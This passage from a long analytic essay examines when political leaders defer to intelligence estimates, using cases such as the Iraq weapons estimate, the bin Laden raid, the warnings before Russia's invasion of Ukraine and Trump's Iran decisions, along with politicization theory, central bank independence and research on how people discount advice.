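Senior U.S. officials had made up their minds about Iraq's weapons before they saw the 2002 intelligence estimate. In August 2002 Vice President Dick Cheney said there was "no doubt" that Saddam Hussein had weapons of mass destruction. Senators, not the White House, asked for the estimate, and the intelligence agencies wrote it in about three weeks. President Bush and his officials then cited its conclusions to Congress, the public and the United Nations. Several of their claims went further than the intelligence did, according to the Senate investigation that Crail describes in *Senate Committee Completes Iraq Intel Probe*.

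The second set was two papers from January 2003 about what would follow an invasion of Iraq. They described building a stable democracy there as a "long, difficult and probably turbulent" task. According to In These Times, they also warned that ethnic and religious leaders would be unwilling to share power, and that the aftermath could encourage al-Qaeda attacks and give Iran an opening to interfere. The New Republic's *Intelligence Failure* adds that the CIA and the Pentagon's intelligence agency expected the United States to need a large, long-term force to contain the violence.

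The Bush administration planned for a short occupation of Iraq. Cheney said on television three days before the war that Iraqis would greet American troops as liberators. US forces took Baghdad within three weeks. They found no stockpiles of chemical or biological weapons, and investigators later concluded that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991. An insurgency began within months, and by 2006 Sunni and Shia militias were killing thousands of civilians a month.

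A bipartisan Senate investigation concluded in 2004 that the agencies had overstated their main judgments about Iraq's weapons or made them without support from the underlying intelligence, according to NNBW's *Senate report condemns Iraq prewar intelligence*. Investigators and critics still disagree about why. The Senate committee found no evidence that officials had pressured analysts to change their conclusions, and blamed poor analysis and management. The Carnegie Endowment objected that the same managers and methods had produced more cautious and more accurate estimates every year from 1998 to 2001, so something else must have changed in 2002. New evidence, such as the aluminum tubes, explains part of the change, but the agencies' certainty rose more than that evidence justified. Analysts could tell which answer their readers expected without an explicit order.

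Bush had some reasonable grounds for believing the weapons estimate. Saddam had used chemical weapons in the 1980s and obstructed inspectors in the 1990s, and most foreign services also suspected that he had kept some. Those grounds weakened over the winter, when inspectors returned to Iraq and found no stockpiles. It is more doubtful that Bush deferred to the estimate. Pillar wrote in 2006 that the intelligence had played a strikingly small part in the decision to go to war. By the definitions used here, Bush's use of the estimate was mostly agreement or cover. Members of Congress, who had to vote within days, were the most likely to have deferred to it.

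Senators also disagreed about how much credit the January papers deserve. When the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence released them in 2007, its Democratic chairman said the agencies had given "plenty of warning" (*Rockefeller Unveils Phase II Report on "Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Postwar Iraq"*, 2007). Republican members replied that the release exaggerated the papers' importance, because the analysts had relied more on expertise than on hard intelligence. Senator Dianne Feinstein, quoted in The Nation, thought the committee should also have said that many of the predictions had proved correct.

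The Republican objection is partly right, since a paper that lists many possible troubles will usually look accurate after a war that goes badly. But the objection applies at least as well to the weapons estimate, which the administration did not hold to that standard in October. Analysts had little recent evidence about the weapons and filled the gaps with assumptions about Saddam.

### Obama and the bin Laden raid, 2011

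In 2010 the CIA followed a courier to a walled compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan, and came to suspect that Osama bin Laden was living there. Nobody had seen his face or heard his voice. Friedman and Zeckhauser report in *Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability* that officials' estimates of the chance that he was there ranged from 30 or 40 percent to 95 percent. WUSF (2014) reports that the CIA's lead analyst on the case gave the highest estimate, 90 or 95 percent, while the agency's deputy director put it at 60 percent and other analysts at 40 percent.

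President Obama discounted the most confident advice he received about bin Laden's location, although he had strong reasons to want it to be right. He had made finding bin Laden a priority for the CIA, and as a candidate he had promised to strike him inside Pakistan if its government would not. A week after the raid he told CBS that "this was still a 55-45 situation", and according to other accounts he called it 50-50.

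Obama approved a helicopter raid over the objections of Vice President Joe Biden, who wanted to wait for better evidence. Bombing the compound would have put no American soldiers at risk, but it might have been impossible to confirm who had died. Navy commandos landed early on 2 May, local time, and killed bin Laden.

Bin Laden's presence is only weak evidence that the 95 percent estimate was better than the 40 percent one. Someone who had thought the two equally credible should now consider the higher one about 2.4 times as credible as the lower (95 ÷ 40). The sceptics also had a respectable reason for doubt, as some of them had worked on intelligence about Iraq's weapons. Michael Morell, the deputy director, has said that the circumstantial case for those weapons had been stronger than the one for Abbottabad.

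Scholars disagree about what Obama should have done with the numbers. He complained afterwards of "probabilities that disguised uncertainty", as quoted in John Kay's *The Point Of Probabilities*. Friedman and Zeckhauser answer that a decision-maker can always condense a range of probabilities into a single figure, which is clearer. A simple average of 95, 60 and 40, for example, is 65. They think Obama settled on about 50-50. Kay thinks Obama meant instead that he had to decide without knowing whether bin Laden was there.

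The disagreement matters to the decision only if some of the estimates would have justified the raid and others would not. If we ignore the chance that the raid would go wrong with bin Laden at home, that depends on how the benefit of finding him compared with the harm of raiding the wrong house. If the benefit was twice the harm, the raid made sense at any probability above one in three, so even an estimate of 40 percent justified going ahead. If the two were equal, the threshold was 50 percent, and Obama had to decide which analysts to believe. His decision to go ahead is consistent with both cases, so we can't tell from it how much weight he gave to anyone's estimate.

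### The warnings before Russia invaded Ukraine, 2021 to 2022

American officials began warning of a major Russian attack on Ukraine in October 2021. Gustafson, Lomas and Wagner (2024), in *Intelligence warning in the Ukraine war, Autumn 2021*, cite US officials who said they had penetrated Russia's political and military leadership and had "extraordinary detail" on its plans. By December the Americans expected a force of up to 175,000 troops, able to attack early in 2022. They were less sure whether Vladimir Putin would use it, and said until well into January that he had not decided. Less than a week before the attack, President Biden said he was "convinced" it would come. Analysts also suggested several dates in January and February that passed without an attack.

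Most of NATO did not believe that a full-scale invasion of Ukraine was coming. *Western Perceptions* (Sweijs, van Aken and colleagues, 2025) sorts the allied governments by their public statements. The United States, Britain, Canada and the countries closest to Russia, including Poland, Norway, Romania and the Baltic states, thought a full-scale invasion likely. Many Western European governments thought it unlikely. This method is rough, because a government that wants to keep negotiating may say publicly that war is unlikely while privately fearing it. But later testimony from intelligence officials supports the general picture. A former vice president of Germany's foreign intelligence service, the BND, says in Ukrinform's *All Western intelligence agencies underestimate Ukrainian resistance* that most European services expected a limited attack at worst.

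Germany had spent decades trying to make Russia a partner through trade, and bought more than half of its natural gas there. *A Friendship Betrayed* (2025) reports that Berlin distrusted American intelligence partly because of the mistakes over Iraq in 2003. The paper is the German chapter of *Blinded By Bias*, the study to which *Western Perceptions* belongs, which is based on interviews with 44 senior officials from five countries and NATO headquarters. One senior official, the source of most of the chapter's German quotations, recalled a general view in Berlin that Putin seemed about to attack but would have to be mad to go through with it. Germany prepared economic sanctions in case the warnings were right, but refused to send weapons.

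French military intelligence had followed Russia's build-up closely and reasoned that conquering Ukraine would have a "monstrous cost" for Russia, which had other options. According to Gustafson and colleagues, it changed its view only on the evening before the attack, because of intelligence from allies. The French were right that the war would badly hurt Russia, since American officials later put Russian casualties by August 2023 at about 300,000. But they wrongly assumed that Putin would make the same calculation.

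President Volodymyr Zelensky had the most at stake and also doubted the warnings. When Biden told him that Kyiv was a likely target, he reportedly replied, "No they aren't". He thought Russia had massed its troops to frighten Ukraine, and he worried that the warnings were damaging the Ukrainian economy, at an estimated cost of more than $15 billion. His commander-in-chief, Valery Zaluzhny, wanted to mobilise faster but met political resistance. Ukrainian planners expected the main attack in the eastern Donbas region, where fighting had gone on since 2014, and treated the force north of Kyiv as a diversion. When Russia invaded on 24 February 2022, its troops north of Kyiv outnumbered the defenders by about twelve to one.

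Zelensky has defended his choice not to alarm the public in advance, arguing that people would have fled and Russia would have found a country in chaos. That is a reasonable argument against frightening the public, but it does not explain why the army prepared for the wrong attack. Gustafson and colleagues conclude that he and his inner circle really did think an invasion would be irrational, and an intelligence advisor close to him said that he had believed until the last moment that Putin was bluffing.

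The same American analysts were badly wrong about what would happen next. They thought Kyiv could easily fall, and the secretary of Ukraine's security council recalls hearing that Russia would conquer the country in four to five days. US officials reportedly offered to evacuate Zelensky. He stayed, and Ukraine held its capital. If he had deferred to the Americans on everything, his army would have been better prepared in the north, but he might also have accepted the evacuation.

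The Biden administration and the British government did act on the warning that Russia would invade. They declassified intelligence to persuade allies and sent anti-tank weapons beforehand. But the estimate underestimated Ukraine, and some critics think the West would have sent more arms sooner if it had expected the country to survive.

### Trump and Iran, 2025 and 2026

In March 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, the director of national intelligence, told Congress that US intelligence agencies did not believe Iran was building a nuclear weapon, and that its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, had not restarted the weapons programme he suspended in 2003. She added that Iran's stock of enriched uranium was the largest it had ever been and unprecedented for a country without nuclear weapons.

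President Trump had said for years that Iran must never have a bomb, and in his first term he had withdrawn from the agreement that limited its enrichment. He also distrusted the intelligence agencies and often dismissed their findings as politically motivated. Israel attacked Iran in June 2025, arguing that it was close to a weapon. When a reporter reminded Trump of Gabbard's testimony, he replied, "I don't care what she said," and added that he thought Iran had been very close to having one. American aircraft bombed three nuclear sites a few days later.

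Trump and Gabbard were partly answering different questions. The agencies' estimate was about whether Iran had decided to build a weapon, while Trump was talking about how soon it could have one. Gabbard said later that June that Iran could produce a weapon within weeks to months if it chose to. A president who thought that too short a warning could have accepted the estimate in full and still ordered the strikes. But Trump simply said she was wrong. The strikes didn't settle the argument, because they could not show whether Khamenei would have ordered a weapon. Trump said they had "obliterated" the programme, while a preliminary Pentagon assessment suggested they had set it back by only months.

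In February 2026 the National Intelligence Council concluded that neither limited strikes nor a long campaign was likely to bring a new government to power in Iran, even if the attackers killed its leaders. Price and Jalonick (2026), in *U.S. intel assessment*, cite two people familiar with the classified document. The analysts thought that no opposition group was ready to take over and that the establishment would try to preserve continuity if Khamenei died.

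The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February and killed Khamenei in the opening attack. Eight days later the country's leading clerics chose his son Mojtaba, whom observers considered even more hardline, to succeed him.

Trump may never have heard this estimate, so it is unclear whether he rejected it. The Daily Herald reported that the White House would not say whether anyone had briefed him on it before he approved the operation. The administration also did not agree on the war's aim. Trump and other officials said at different times that it would set back Iran's nuclear programme or pre-empt a missile attack. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth denied that regime change was the aim, while Trump said he would like to see it. If the aim was to destroy missiles, the council's conclusion was not an argument against the war.

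Trump had said that Iranian missiles could soon reach American cities, but Gabbard declined to tell the Senate in March whether the agencies had estimated if or when that would happen. She said it was not their job to determine what counted as an imminent threat. A former chair of the National Intelligence Council, writing for USC Dornsife, inferred from this that the intelligence agencies had played no part in the decision to go to war. That inference, made from outside the government, is plausible, but Gabbard may have given an answer in private that she would not give in public.

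Trump received another warning before he announced a deal with Iran in June. The director of the CIA told him and other officials in a series of meetings that Tehran was unwilling to make nuclear concessions, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Iran unwilling to make nuclear concessions, CIA director warns, citing US intelligence*. *Trump Celebrates Achieving Absolutely Nothing in Iran* (Turse, 2026), a hostile account, describes the result as a return to the prewar position, with the Strait of Hormuz open and no nuclear agreement. The warning seems to have been right, but Trump may have believed it and wanted to end the fighting anyway.

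The fighting resumed. In July analysts judged that new American strikes were unlikely to soften Iran's negotiating position, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *US Intelligence Says Military Action Unlikely to Change Iran's Negotiating Position* (2026). By early September Iran was determined to continue and might escalate, according to new assessments reported in Ynet's *US intelligence* (2026). Iran's government was still in power, as the council had expected. Almost everything known about these assessments comes from anonymous officials describing classified documents, and officials who leak an estimate often do so because it embarrasses the president.

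### The six cases side by side

| Case | What the experts judged | What the leader already believed or wanted | What the leader did | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, 1941 | Agents warned of attack; the head of military intelligence expected none until Britain was out of the war | Hitler would avoid a second front | Stalin sided with the reassuring assessment and delayed the alert | Germany invaded |
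| Vietnam, 1964–65 | The South was failing; bombing the North would probably not save it, though McCone favoured bombing | Losing the South was unacceptable | Johnson acted on the first judgment and went against the second, which he may not have heard | Escalation failed |
| Iraq, weapons, 2002 | Iraq had banned weapons (high confidence, with dissents) | Iraq had banned weapons | Bush used the estimate to argue for war | Investigators found no stockpiles |
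| Iraq, aftermath, 2003 | Building a democracy would be long, difficult and probably turbulent | The occupation would be short | Bush set the papers aside | Insurgency and civil war |
| Bin Laden, 2011 | 30 or 40 to 95 percent that he was there | Finding him was a priority | Obama treated the odds as about even and ordered the raid | Bin Laden was there |
| Ukraine, 2021–22 | A large invasion was likely; Kyiv could fall quickly | Invasion would be irrational (Kyiv, Paris, Berlin) | Biden acted on the warning; Zelensky and most of Western Europe doubted it | Russia invaded and Kyiv held |
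| Iran, 2025–26 | Iran was not building a bomb; war was unlikely to change the regime | Iran was close to a bomb | Trump dismissed the first estimate and may not have seen the second | The regime survived, and fighting continued in 2026 |

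## Which conditions decide whether an estimate is heeded?

Lyndon Johnson believed his analysts when they told him South Vietnam was failing, but he bombed the North despite their doubts. A leader's temperament therefore can't fully explain which estimates he heeds. The quality of the analysis can't either, since the Bush administration publicised the wrong estimate on Iraq and set the better one aside. Scholars of intelligence have offered several other explanations, but they tend to argue from the same few famous cases. A case that doesn't fit an explanation is therefore more useful for testing it than another that does.

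### Leaders do their own analysis

Stephen Marrin, a former CIA analyst who edits the journal *Intelligence and National Security*, thinks estimates mostly repeat work their readers have already done. Leaders and their senior officials form a view of a foreign problem from their own staff, their foreign counterparts and the news. They prefer that view to any estimate that disagrees with it, and an estimate that agrees is redundant.

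Officials' descriptions of themselves support this. Davis reported in *Defining The Analytic Mission* (1995) that assistant secretaries and White House staff directors see themselves as the "analysts of last resort", and want facts and arguments that help them reach their own conclusions more than they want predictions. One official had been spending over 60 hours a week on a negotiation when the CIA sent him an article about that week's events. He felt insulted: "I am the story. Please tell me what you know that I don't".

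Mattis (2016) adds in *Why Tradecraft Will Not Save Intelligence Analysis* that forecasts are usually unsigned, and that since the 1980s about half of the CIA's analysts have had less than five years' experience. A minister who has dealt with a foreign government for a decade may have good reason to trust her own judgment over an analyst's. Colin Powell, the former secretary of state, told the Senate in 2004 that he held his intelligence officers accountable for their facts but not for their view of what was most likely to happen, because acting on that view was his responsibility. Robert Hutchings, a former chair of the National Intelligence Council, also accepted that leaders often had "valid reasons" for disregarding its advice (quoted in Pielke, *The Politicization of Intelligence*).

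But some estimates change what leaders do, even when the leaders dislike them. In 2007 the US agencies judged that Iran had stopped its nuclear weapons work in 2003. George W. Bush wrote in his memoir that this limited his options, because he could not have explained an attack on a weapons programme that his own agencies considered inactive. Bush did not defer to the estimate, since he still thought Iran dangerous. It limited him because other people had read it, which Marrin's explanation does not account for. It is also hard to show that an estimate was redundant, because a leader who already agrees with it may have got the idea from the analysts' earlier reports.

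Leaders who do their own analysis also use different evidence from their intelligence agencies. Yarhi-Milo (2013), in *In the Eye of the Beholder*, used more than 30,000 archival documents to study how leaders and intelligence agencies judged an adversary's long-term intentions. She examined Britain facing Nazi Germany, and the Carter and second-term Reagan administrations facing the Soviet Union. One established theory holds that observers should watch for actions that are hard to fake, such as withdrawing from a foreign war, and another that they should watch changes in military strength. Yarhi-Milo found mixed support for both. Intelligence agencies did judge intentions from weapons, which they spend much of their effort counting. Leaders relied on their own theories and on vivid information, especially their impressions from meeting the other side's leader. Those who already distrusted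 the adversary could dismiss even a major concession as a trick or an economic necessity.

Neville Chamberlain met Hitler in September 1938 and came away with the mistaken impression that he was a man "who could be relied upon when he had given his word". Reagan's meetings with Mikhail Gorbachev helped convince him, correctly, that Soviet aims were changing, while many American analysts still saw a military build-up. Yarhi-Milo deliberately does not assess who judged correctly, so her findings explain why leaders and analysts disagree but do not show that leaders would do better to defer.

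Ukraine fits Yarhi-Milo's account poorly. If leaders trust meetings and intelligence agencies trust troop counts, the two should have disagreed within each government. In France they agreed. Military intelligence thought Moscow would lose too much by invading, and President Macron said after a long meeting with Vladimir Putin in February 2022 that he had received assurances against escalation. The main disagreement was between countries. The account may fit poorly because Yarhi-Milo studied judgments of long-term aims, and judging an attack that might be weeks away is a different problem.

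Leaders can hold on to their own views partly because the evidence seldom rules them out. Richard Betts argued in 1978 that this makes intelligence failures inevitable. The same reports support several interpretations, and an analyst who picks the right one must still convince a leader who trusts their own judgment and dislikes the message. Critics including Eliot Cohen and Ariel Levite objected that this argument excuses the agencies. In *Intelligence-Policy Relations and the Problem of Politicization*, Rovner (2008) explains their view that leaders ignore analysis when it is late, vague or irrelevant, and that better collection and methods would make it harder to ignore.

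Neither side easily explains Stalin's behaviour in 1941. Ambiguity explains how he could hold his view in April, but not why he hardly changed it when better warnings came in June.

Mattis thinks the Obama administration ignored American agencies on several major issues, even though they had spent the fifteen years after September 11 improving their analytic methods. He doesn't name the issues, and better methods may not have produced more accurate estimates. But if he is right, it counts against the prediction that leaders will stop filtering AI advice once it is good enough.

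### Confidence, commitment and opponents

The Wilson Quarterly's *The Limits of Intelligence* summarises the argument of Robert Jervis, a political scientist at Columbia University, that leaders and analysts clash because analysts raise doubts when leaders need confidence. A president needs the agencies' backing to sell a policy to the public, and also needs to be able to sleep after ordering people into danger. A leader's visible doubts can also spread to the officials who have to carry out the policy. Presidents therefore persuade themselves that the policy they favour is better than the alternatives in every respect, though Jervis saw "no reason to expect the world to be arranged so neatly".

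The Iraq war is good evidence for this. The danger of Iraq's weapons and the difficulty of occupying the country were separate questions, and one could reasonably have believed that the threat was grave and the occupation would be terrible. The administration believed the threat was grave but expected a short occupation. Johnson's case is odder because the estimate he received was good news for the United States. The CIA's Board of National Estimates told him that most of East Asia would not fall if South Vietnam did, which removed his main argument for fighting.

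The bin Laden raid is the clearest counterexample. Obama treated the odds as about even and went ahead without persuading himself that they were better. Because he planned the raid in secret, he didn't have to convince the public beforehand. This suggests that the political need for confidence may matter more than the psychological one, though a single case isn't enough to establish this.

Leaders can legally and easily ignore an unwelcome estimate, while pressing analysts to change it risks a scandal. Rovner argues that leaders who need political support still have a reason to politicize the estimate in this way, because they need the analysts to convince other people. Intelligence agencies hold secrets, so their endorsement carries unusual weight with people who can't check it.

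In Rovner's model, politicization in a democracy requires that the leader has made a public commitment and that a domestic group opposes it with enough power to damage the policy or the leader's career. A leader who has made no commitment is free to listen to the analysts or ignore them, and one without serious opponents has nobody to win over. When both the commitment and the opposition are strong, Rovner expects direct pressure, such as rewards and threats aimed at particular conclusions. When they are weaker, he expects hints about which answer would be welcome.

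He tests the model on six cases in three pairs. In early 1964, Johnson had avoided a firm commitment in Vietnam, and a Gallup poll found that only 37 percent of Americans paid more than fleeting attention to it. Johnson let the unwelcome estimates pass without trying to change them. By 1967 he had committed himself to wearing the enemy down, and he faced an antiwar movement and a restless Congress. CIA analysts then calculated that the enemy force might be twice as large as the military's figure. The CIA and the military had different but plausible rules about whom to count, and the White House pushed the CIA into accepting the lower number.

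The second pair of cases concerns Soviet missiles. Richard Nixon despised the CIA and was inclined to ignore it until 1969, when he needed Congress to pay for a missile defence system. His administration then pressed for a more alarming estimate of the Soviet SS-9 missile. Gerald Ford got on well with the agencies until Reagan challenged him for the Republican nomination in 1976. Ford then let a group of hawks known as Team B compete with the official estimators. The model predicts that Ford would press the agencies directly, but he used this indirect method instead. Rovner thinks Ford meant to return to détente after the election and didn't want to push the agencies too far. Rovner admits that a model based on public commitments can't account for private plans.

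The last pair is American and British intelligence on Iraq. British analysts work much closer to ministers than American analysts do to the White House. If closeness caused politicization, the problem should have been worse in London, yet Rovner found much the same pattern in both capitals. Lamanna (2011) suggests that the incentive to politicize may instead affect how close analysts get. American officials have more incentive because of less secrecy, less centralised politics and larger agencies, so analysts there keep their distance.

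Rovner chose nearly all the prominent American episodes of politicization in four decades. These cases can show that commitment and opposition were present when politicization occurred, but they are poor evidence of how often both are present without it. Changes within cases help his argument, since Nixon and Ford behaved differently when their political needs changed. The Vietnam estimate of early 1963 is a problem for his argument, because McCone sent back the pessimistic draft before the war had become a major public controversy. Rovner could answer that McCone was enforcing his own opinion rather than serving a leader's campaign, but the drafters had also consulted policymakers before they changed the draft.

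Politicization is also hard to recognise from outside. Jervis asked how anyone can tell a leader who is checking the analysts' work from one who is demanding a different answer, and suspected that most people decide based on their side of the policy debate. One of Rovner's signs of pressure is an estimate that hides uncertainty, but overconfident analysts can write such an estimate without being pressured. In the dispute over Iraq, Duck of Minerva's *Politics, Intelligence, and Academic Analysis* objects to Jervis's emphasis on the analysts' own errors, because the public campaign for war had begun before they wrote the weapons estimate. That is a strong argument that the estimate did not cause the war, but it doesn't show how much of the estimate's confidence came from pressure.

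Politicization also makes later estimates worse. Once the agencies had published their conclusions about Iraq, revising them would have meant publicly admitting a serious error. Tyler Drumheller, who ran the CIA's European division, spent months pursuing a well-placed source who claimed that Iraq had no active weapons programme. According to Drumheller, a colleague told one of his subordinates that the matter was no longer about intelligence but "about regime change." A leader who has pressed analysts for an answer may then take their agreement as independent confirmation, which can look like deference to outsiders.

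### Specific warnings and the cost of acting on them

Warnings of attack are a different test of these ideas, because the leader usually wants to prevent the attack. Erik Dahl argued in *Intelligence and Surprise Attack* (2013) that broad strategic warnings seldom produce action. He argued that leaders act when they have specific, tactical warning and are receptive to it, meaning they take the threat seriously and trust the intelligence.

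Dahl compares Pearl Harbor with Midway. Before December 1941, American commanders had ample warning that war with Japan was likely, but nobody told them that a fleet was approaching Hawaii. In May 1942, navy codebreakers learned that Japan would attack a place it called "AF". They suspected Midway, so they had the base there announce by uncoded radio that its water plant had broken down, and soon intercepted a Japanese message reporting that AF was short of water. They forecast the place, the approximate date and the direction of the attack. Admiral Chester Nimitz sent his three available carriers to meet it, and they sank four Japanese carriers. A few weeks earlier, the codebreakers had also forecast a Japanese advance into the Coral Sea, so Nimitz had recent evidence that they were reliable.

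Specific warnings were not enough for Stalin or Volodymyr Zelensky, which supports Dahl's view that receptivity matters too. But Dahl's explanation becomes circular if we infer that a leader was receptive from the fact that he acted. Avoiding this would require measuring the leader's belief and trust beforehand, which historians can seldom do. Midway was also an unusually easy case because Nimitz was already at war, positioning ships was his job, and he didn't have to persuade voters or an industry.

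The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulated American airline security before September 11, had to deal with the airline industry. Marrin describes the case in *The Future of Intelligence* (Immerman, Betts and colleagues, 2023). In 1994 the FAA noted that hijackers could use fake weapons, or short knives that the rules allowed on board. After a warning in a 1995 National Intelligence Estimate about terrorism against civil aviation, officials briefed airline representatives to persuade them to tighten security. Between April and September 2001, the FAA sent the industry as many as 105 daily intelligence summaries, almost half of which mentioned al-Qaeda or its leader. It urged airlines to "exercise prudence" but introduced no new security measures.

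Marrin attributes this to cost. The airlines had resisted expensive security for years, and the FAA had a duty to promote the industry as well as protect it. No terrorist had hijacked an American airliner since 1986, so the existing rules seemed to be working. The government quickly adopted stricter measures after thousands of people died. Marrin concludes that better analysis would not have prevented the attacks unless it had uncovered details of the plot.

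The 9/11 Commission was more hopeful. It thought analysts who worked through a suicide hijacking step by step would have seen that the terrorists needed someone who could fly a large jet, and could have asked for intelligence about that. Nobody can test either claim. But the FAA's behaviour doesn't quite fit Marrin's broader theory, in which leaders prefer their own analysis. The agency's head and her deputy did not routinely read the daily intelligence. Security officials accepted that the threat existed but did not address the expensive problem.

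*Warning about War* (2020), by Christoph Meyer, Chiara De Franco and Florian Otto, treats warning as an attempt at persuasion. The recipient has to notice the warning, accept it, rank it above other problems and want to act. Success depends on the credibility of the source, the content of the message and the drawbacks of acting. These steps help distinguish cases that otherwise look alike. Trump may never have noticed the 2026 estimate that war would not change Iran's government. Zelensky noticed the American warnings but did not accept them. The FAA accepted that there was a threat but ranked it below the cost of new rules. Germany half believed the warnings about Ukraine and chose a response it could tolerate.

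How a government makes decisions affects whether a leader notices an estimate. Mattis cites the historian Christopher Andrew's view that only Dwight Eisenhower, John F. Kennedy and the elder George Bush, among modern presidents, had a flair for using intelligence. According to other scholars, Eisenhower and Bush also ran the most disciplined policy processes. In Johnson's White House, the working group's final report left out the analysts' dissent about bombing. An estimate can also get lost among many others. Richard Clarke, the White House counterterrorism coordinator before September 11, said a warning about suicide hijacking would have been one theory among tens or hundreds of thousands of threat reports.

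An explanation with this many factors can fit almost any outcome in hindsight. It is also little help in judging whether an estimate is accurate. The 2002 estimate on Iraqi weapons was wrong, yet it passed every stage of persuasion with members of Congress.

### When institutions fix deference in advance

In all of these cases the leader was free to reject the advice. Many governments have given up that freedom over interest rates. Days after winning the May 1997 election, Britain's Labour government handed the decision to the Bank of England. Ministers still set the inflation target, but a committee at the bank chooses the interest rate it thinks will meet that target, and in normal times ministers can't overrule it. The government delegated the decision rather than asking for advice, which settled in advance whose judgment would prevail.

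Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott explained in 1977 why a government might want to bind itself in this way. In an invented example, the harm from inflation equals half the square of the inflation rate. The government gains 4 units for each percentage point by which inflation exceeds what people expected, because the surprise briefly raises employment. Whatever people expect, the government does best by choosing 4 percent, since beyond that each extra point does more harm than good. People can work this out, so they expect 4 percent and set wages and prices to match. Inflation of 4 percent then surprises nobody, so the country suffers 8 units of harm without any rise in employment.

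A believable promise of zero inflation would avoid that loss. But if people believed it, the government could break it and gain 16 units from the surprise while losing 8. The promise is more credible when someone without that temptation sets interest rates. So the government gains from deferring to the central bank even if its own economists are just as good.

Alberto Alesina and Lawrence Summers found in 1993 that rich countries with more independent central banks had lower inflation and did not grow more slowly. Adam Posen objected that powerful opponents of inflation, especially in the financial industry, might be the cause of both the independence and the low inflation.

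Turkey shows how a leader can take such a decision back. President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, who believed that high interest rates cause inflation, dismissed three central bank governors between 2019 and 2021. The bank then cut rates while prices were rising, and annual inflation passed 80 percent in 2022. After winning re-election in 2023, he appointed officials who raised rates steeply. The feedback was faster and more public than it usually is in foreign policy, but he still took well over a year to change course.

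Leaders seldom bind themselves like this in foreign policy, partly because they would gain less from it. A central bank works better when people can predict what it will do, but an enemy could exploit a government that had to follow a known rule. Ministers can also give a central bank a numerical target and judge it by the result. They have no comparable target for weighing an ally's survival against their own soldiers' lives, and people who disagree about that will not accept an expert's answer as a technical matter. A central bank also sets interest rates several times a year and can usually reverse a mistake, but a government can't undo an invasion.

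A rule that binds leaders to an estimate will work only if they can't also control the estimate. The Pressler amendment, a 1985 US law, cut off most aid to Pakistan unless the president certified each year that Pakistan did not possess a nuclear explosive device. The cutoff was automatic, but it depended on the president's judgment, so the political pressure fell on that judgment. Ronald Reagan and then George Bush kept certifying while evidence of Pakistan's nuclear progress accumulated, because they wanted its help against the Soviet army in Afghanistan. Bush stopped in 1990, after the Soviet withdrawal.

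### Seven conditions that favour deference

Nobody has tested these conditions on a representative sample of estimates. The ratings reflect how consistently each condition fits the cases and how well it withstands the objections.

1. No prior commitment: well supported. Johnson, Bush and Trump all resisted estimates that threatened positions they had already taken, and Rovner's cases show the same leaders becoming less tolerant of analysts after they committed themselves. Commitment to a goal may do less harm than commitment to a belief about the facts. Obama badly wanted to find bin Laden and still discounted the most confident estimate.

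2. Specific and actionable content: moderately supported. It helped at Midway, and policymakers regularly ask for it. It does little for a leader who distrusts the source, and a specific warning can damage its own credibility when the predicted date passes quietly.

3. A visible record: plausible, with thin evidence. Nimitz had just seen his codebreakers succeed, and Germany held the Iraq failure against American intelligence almost twenty years later. Most leaders have no tally of their analysts' forecasts, so they may remember one conspicuous mistake better than many routine successes.

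4. Trusted goals: moderately supported by the cases, and strongly by the theory of advice. Stalin discounted Churchill's warning because he thought Britain wanted to draw him into the war. Distrust doesn't stop a leader from using an agency, however, as Nixon's use of the CIA in the missile defence debate shows.

5. Low political cost: well supported. The FAA's inaction and Germany's choice of sanctions over weapons both fit. But cost affects whether a leader acts more clearly than whether they believe the estimate, so some apparent refusals to defer may have been refusals to pay.

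6. Fast feedback: weakly supported in foreign policy, where few cases offer any. Central banking provides better evidence, though its clear targets and repeated decisions make it hard to isolate the effect of feedback. Erdoğan's persistence suggests that feedback works slowly on a leader with a firm theory.

7. A personal relationship: mixed. The CIA anthology reports that many policymakers define good support as regular contact with people who understand their specific needs, but this is evidence about what they like. McCone had a cold relationship with Johnson. Richard Helms, who was the CIA's director by 1967, had Johnson's respect and a regular seat at high-level discussions, and it was under Helms that the White House forced the CIA to accept the lower count of enemy troops.

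## How does motivated reasoning filter advice?

A president who discounts her analysts' advice may think too highly of her own judgment. Or she may be engaged in motivated reasoning, which means she wants a particular answer and holds evidence against it to a stricter standard. Either way, her view changes little. But an overconfident president would also have discounted the opposite advice, while a president who wanted that answer would have accepted it more readily.

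In the garrison example, the president thinks the city can hold for 70 days, and her analysts' estimate deserves a weight of 0.8 because their errors are half the size of hers. If she wrongly believes she is as accurate as they are, she will give their estimate a weight of 0.5 whether they say 40 days or 100. If she wants the city to hold, she might give 0.8 to an estimate of 100 days and 0.2 to an estimate of 40. Her average weight across the two estimates would again be 0.5, so the average can't distinguish overconfidence from motivated reasoning. To tell them apart, a researcher has to keep the evidence the same and change only which side it favours.

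A leader can lose a piece of advice at five stages, and overconfidence and motivated reasoning work differently at each.

| Stage | Overconfident leader | Leader who wants a particular answer |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of advisor | Consults few people | Consults people who are likely to agree |
| Choice of question | Asks little, because she thinks she knows | Asks what could help her case and avoids the awkward question |
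| Attention | Skims everything | Accepts welcome reports quickly and searches unwelcome ones for flaws |
| Evaluation | Gives all advice too little weight | Demands more proof from unwelcome advice |
| Use | Seldom changes her plans | Acts on advice that suits her and finds the rest irrelevant |

### The ordinary discount

People underweight advice even when they have no stake in the answer. Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000) called this egocentric discounting in *Advice Taking in Decision Making*. They measured how much weight people gave advice in three studies and their willingness to pay for it in a fourth. Participants formed opinions of advisors quickly, and an advisor could lose a good reputation more easily than gain one.

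Across 129 samples with 17,296 participants, the average weight of advice was 0.39, meaning that people moved 39 percent of the way from their own estimate towards the advisor's. The best weight is 0.5 if the two people are equally accurate and their errors are independent. A weight of 0.39 would suit someone whose typical error was a fifth smaller than the advisor's. The true average may be a little lower, because studies that found low weights seem less likely to have been published. Participants moved 48 percent of the way when they had reason to think the advice was good, 37 percent when they knew nothing about its quality, and 32 percent when they had reason to think it was poor. The last two figures are not clearly different.

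This discount does little harm when the advisor and the person advised are equally accurate. Moving 39 percent of the way toward the advice reduces the person's typical error to 72 percent of what it was, and moving halfway reduces it to 71 percent. The discount does more harm when the advisor is much better. In the garrison example, a president who gave her analysts a weight of 0.48 would typically miss by about 11 days instead of 9.

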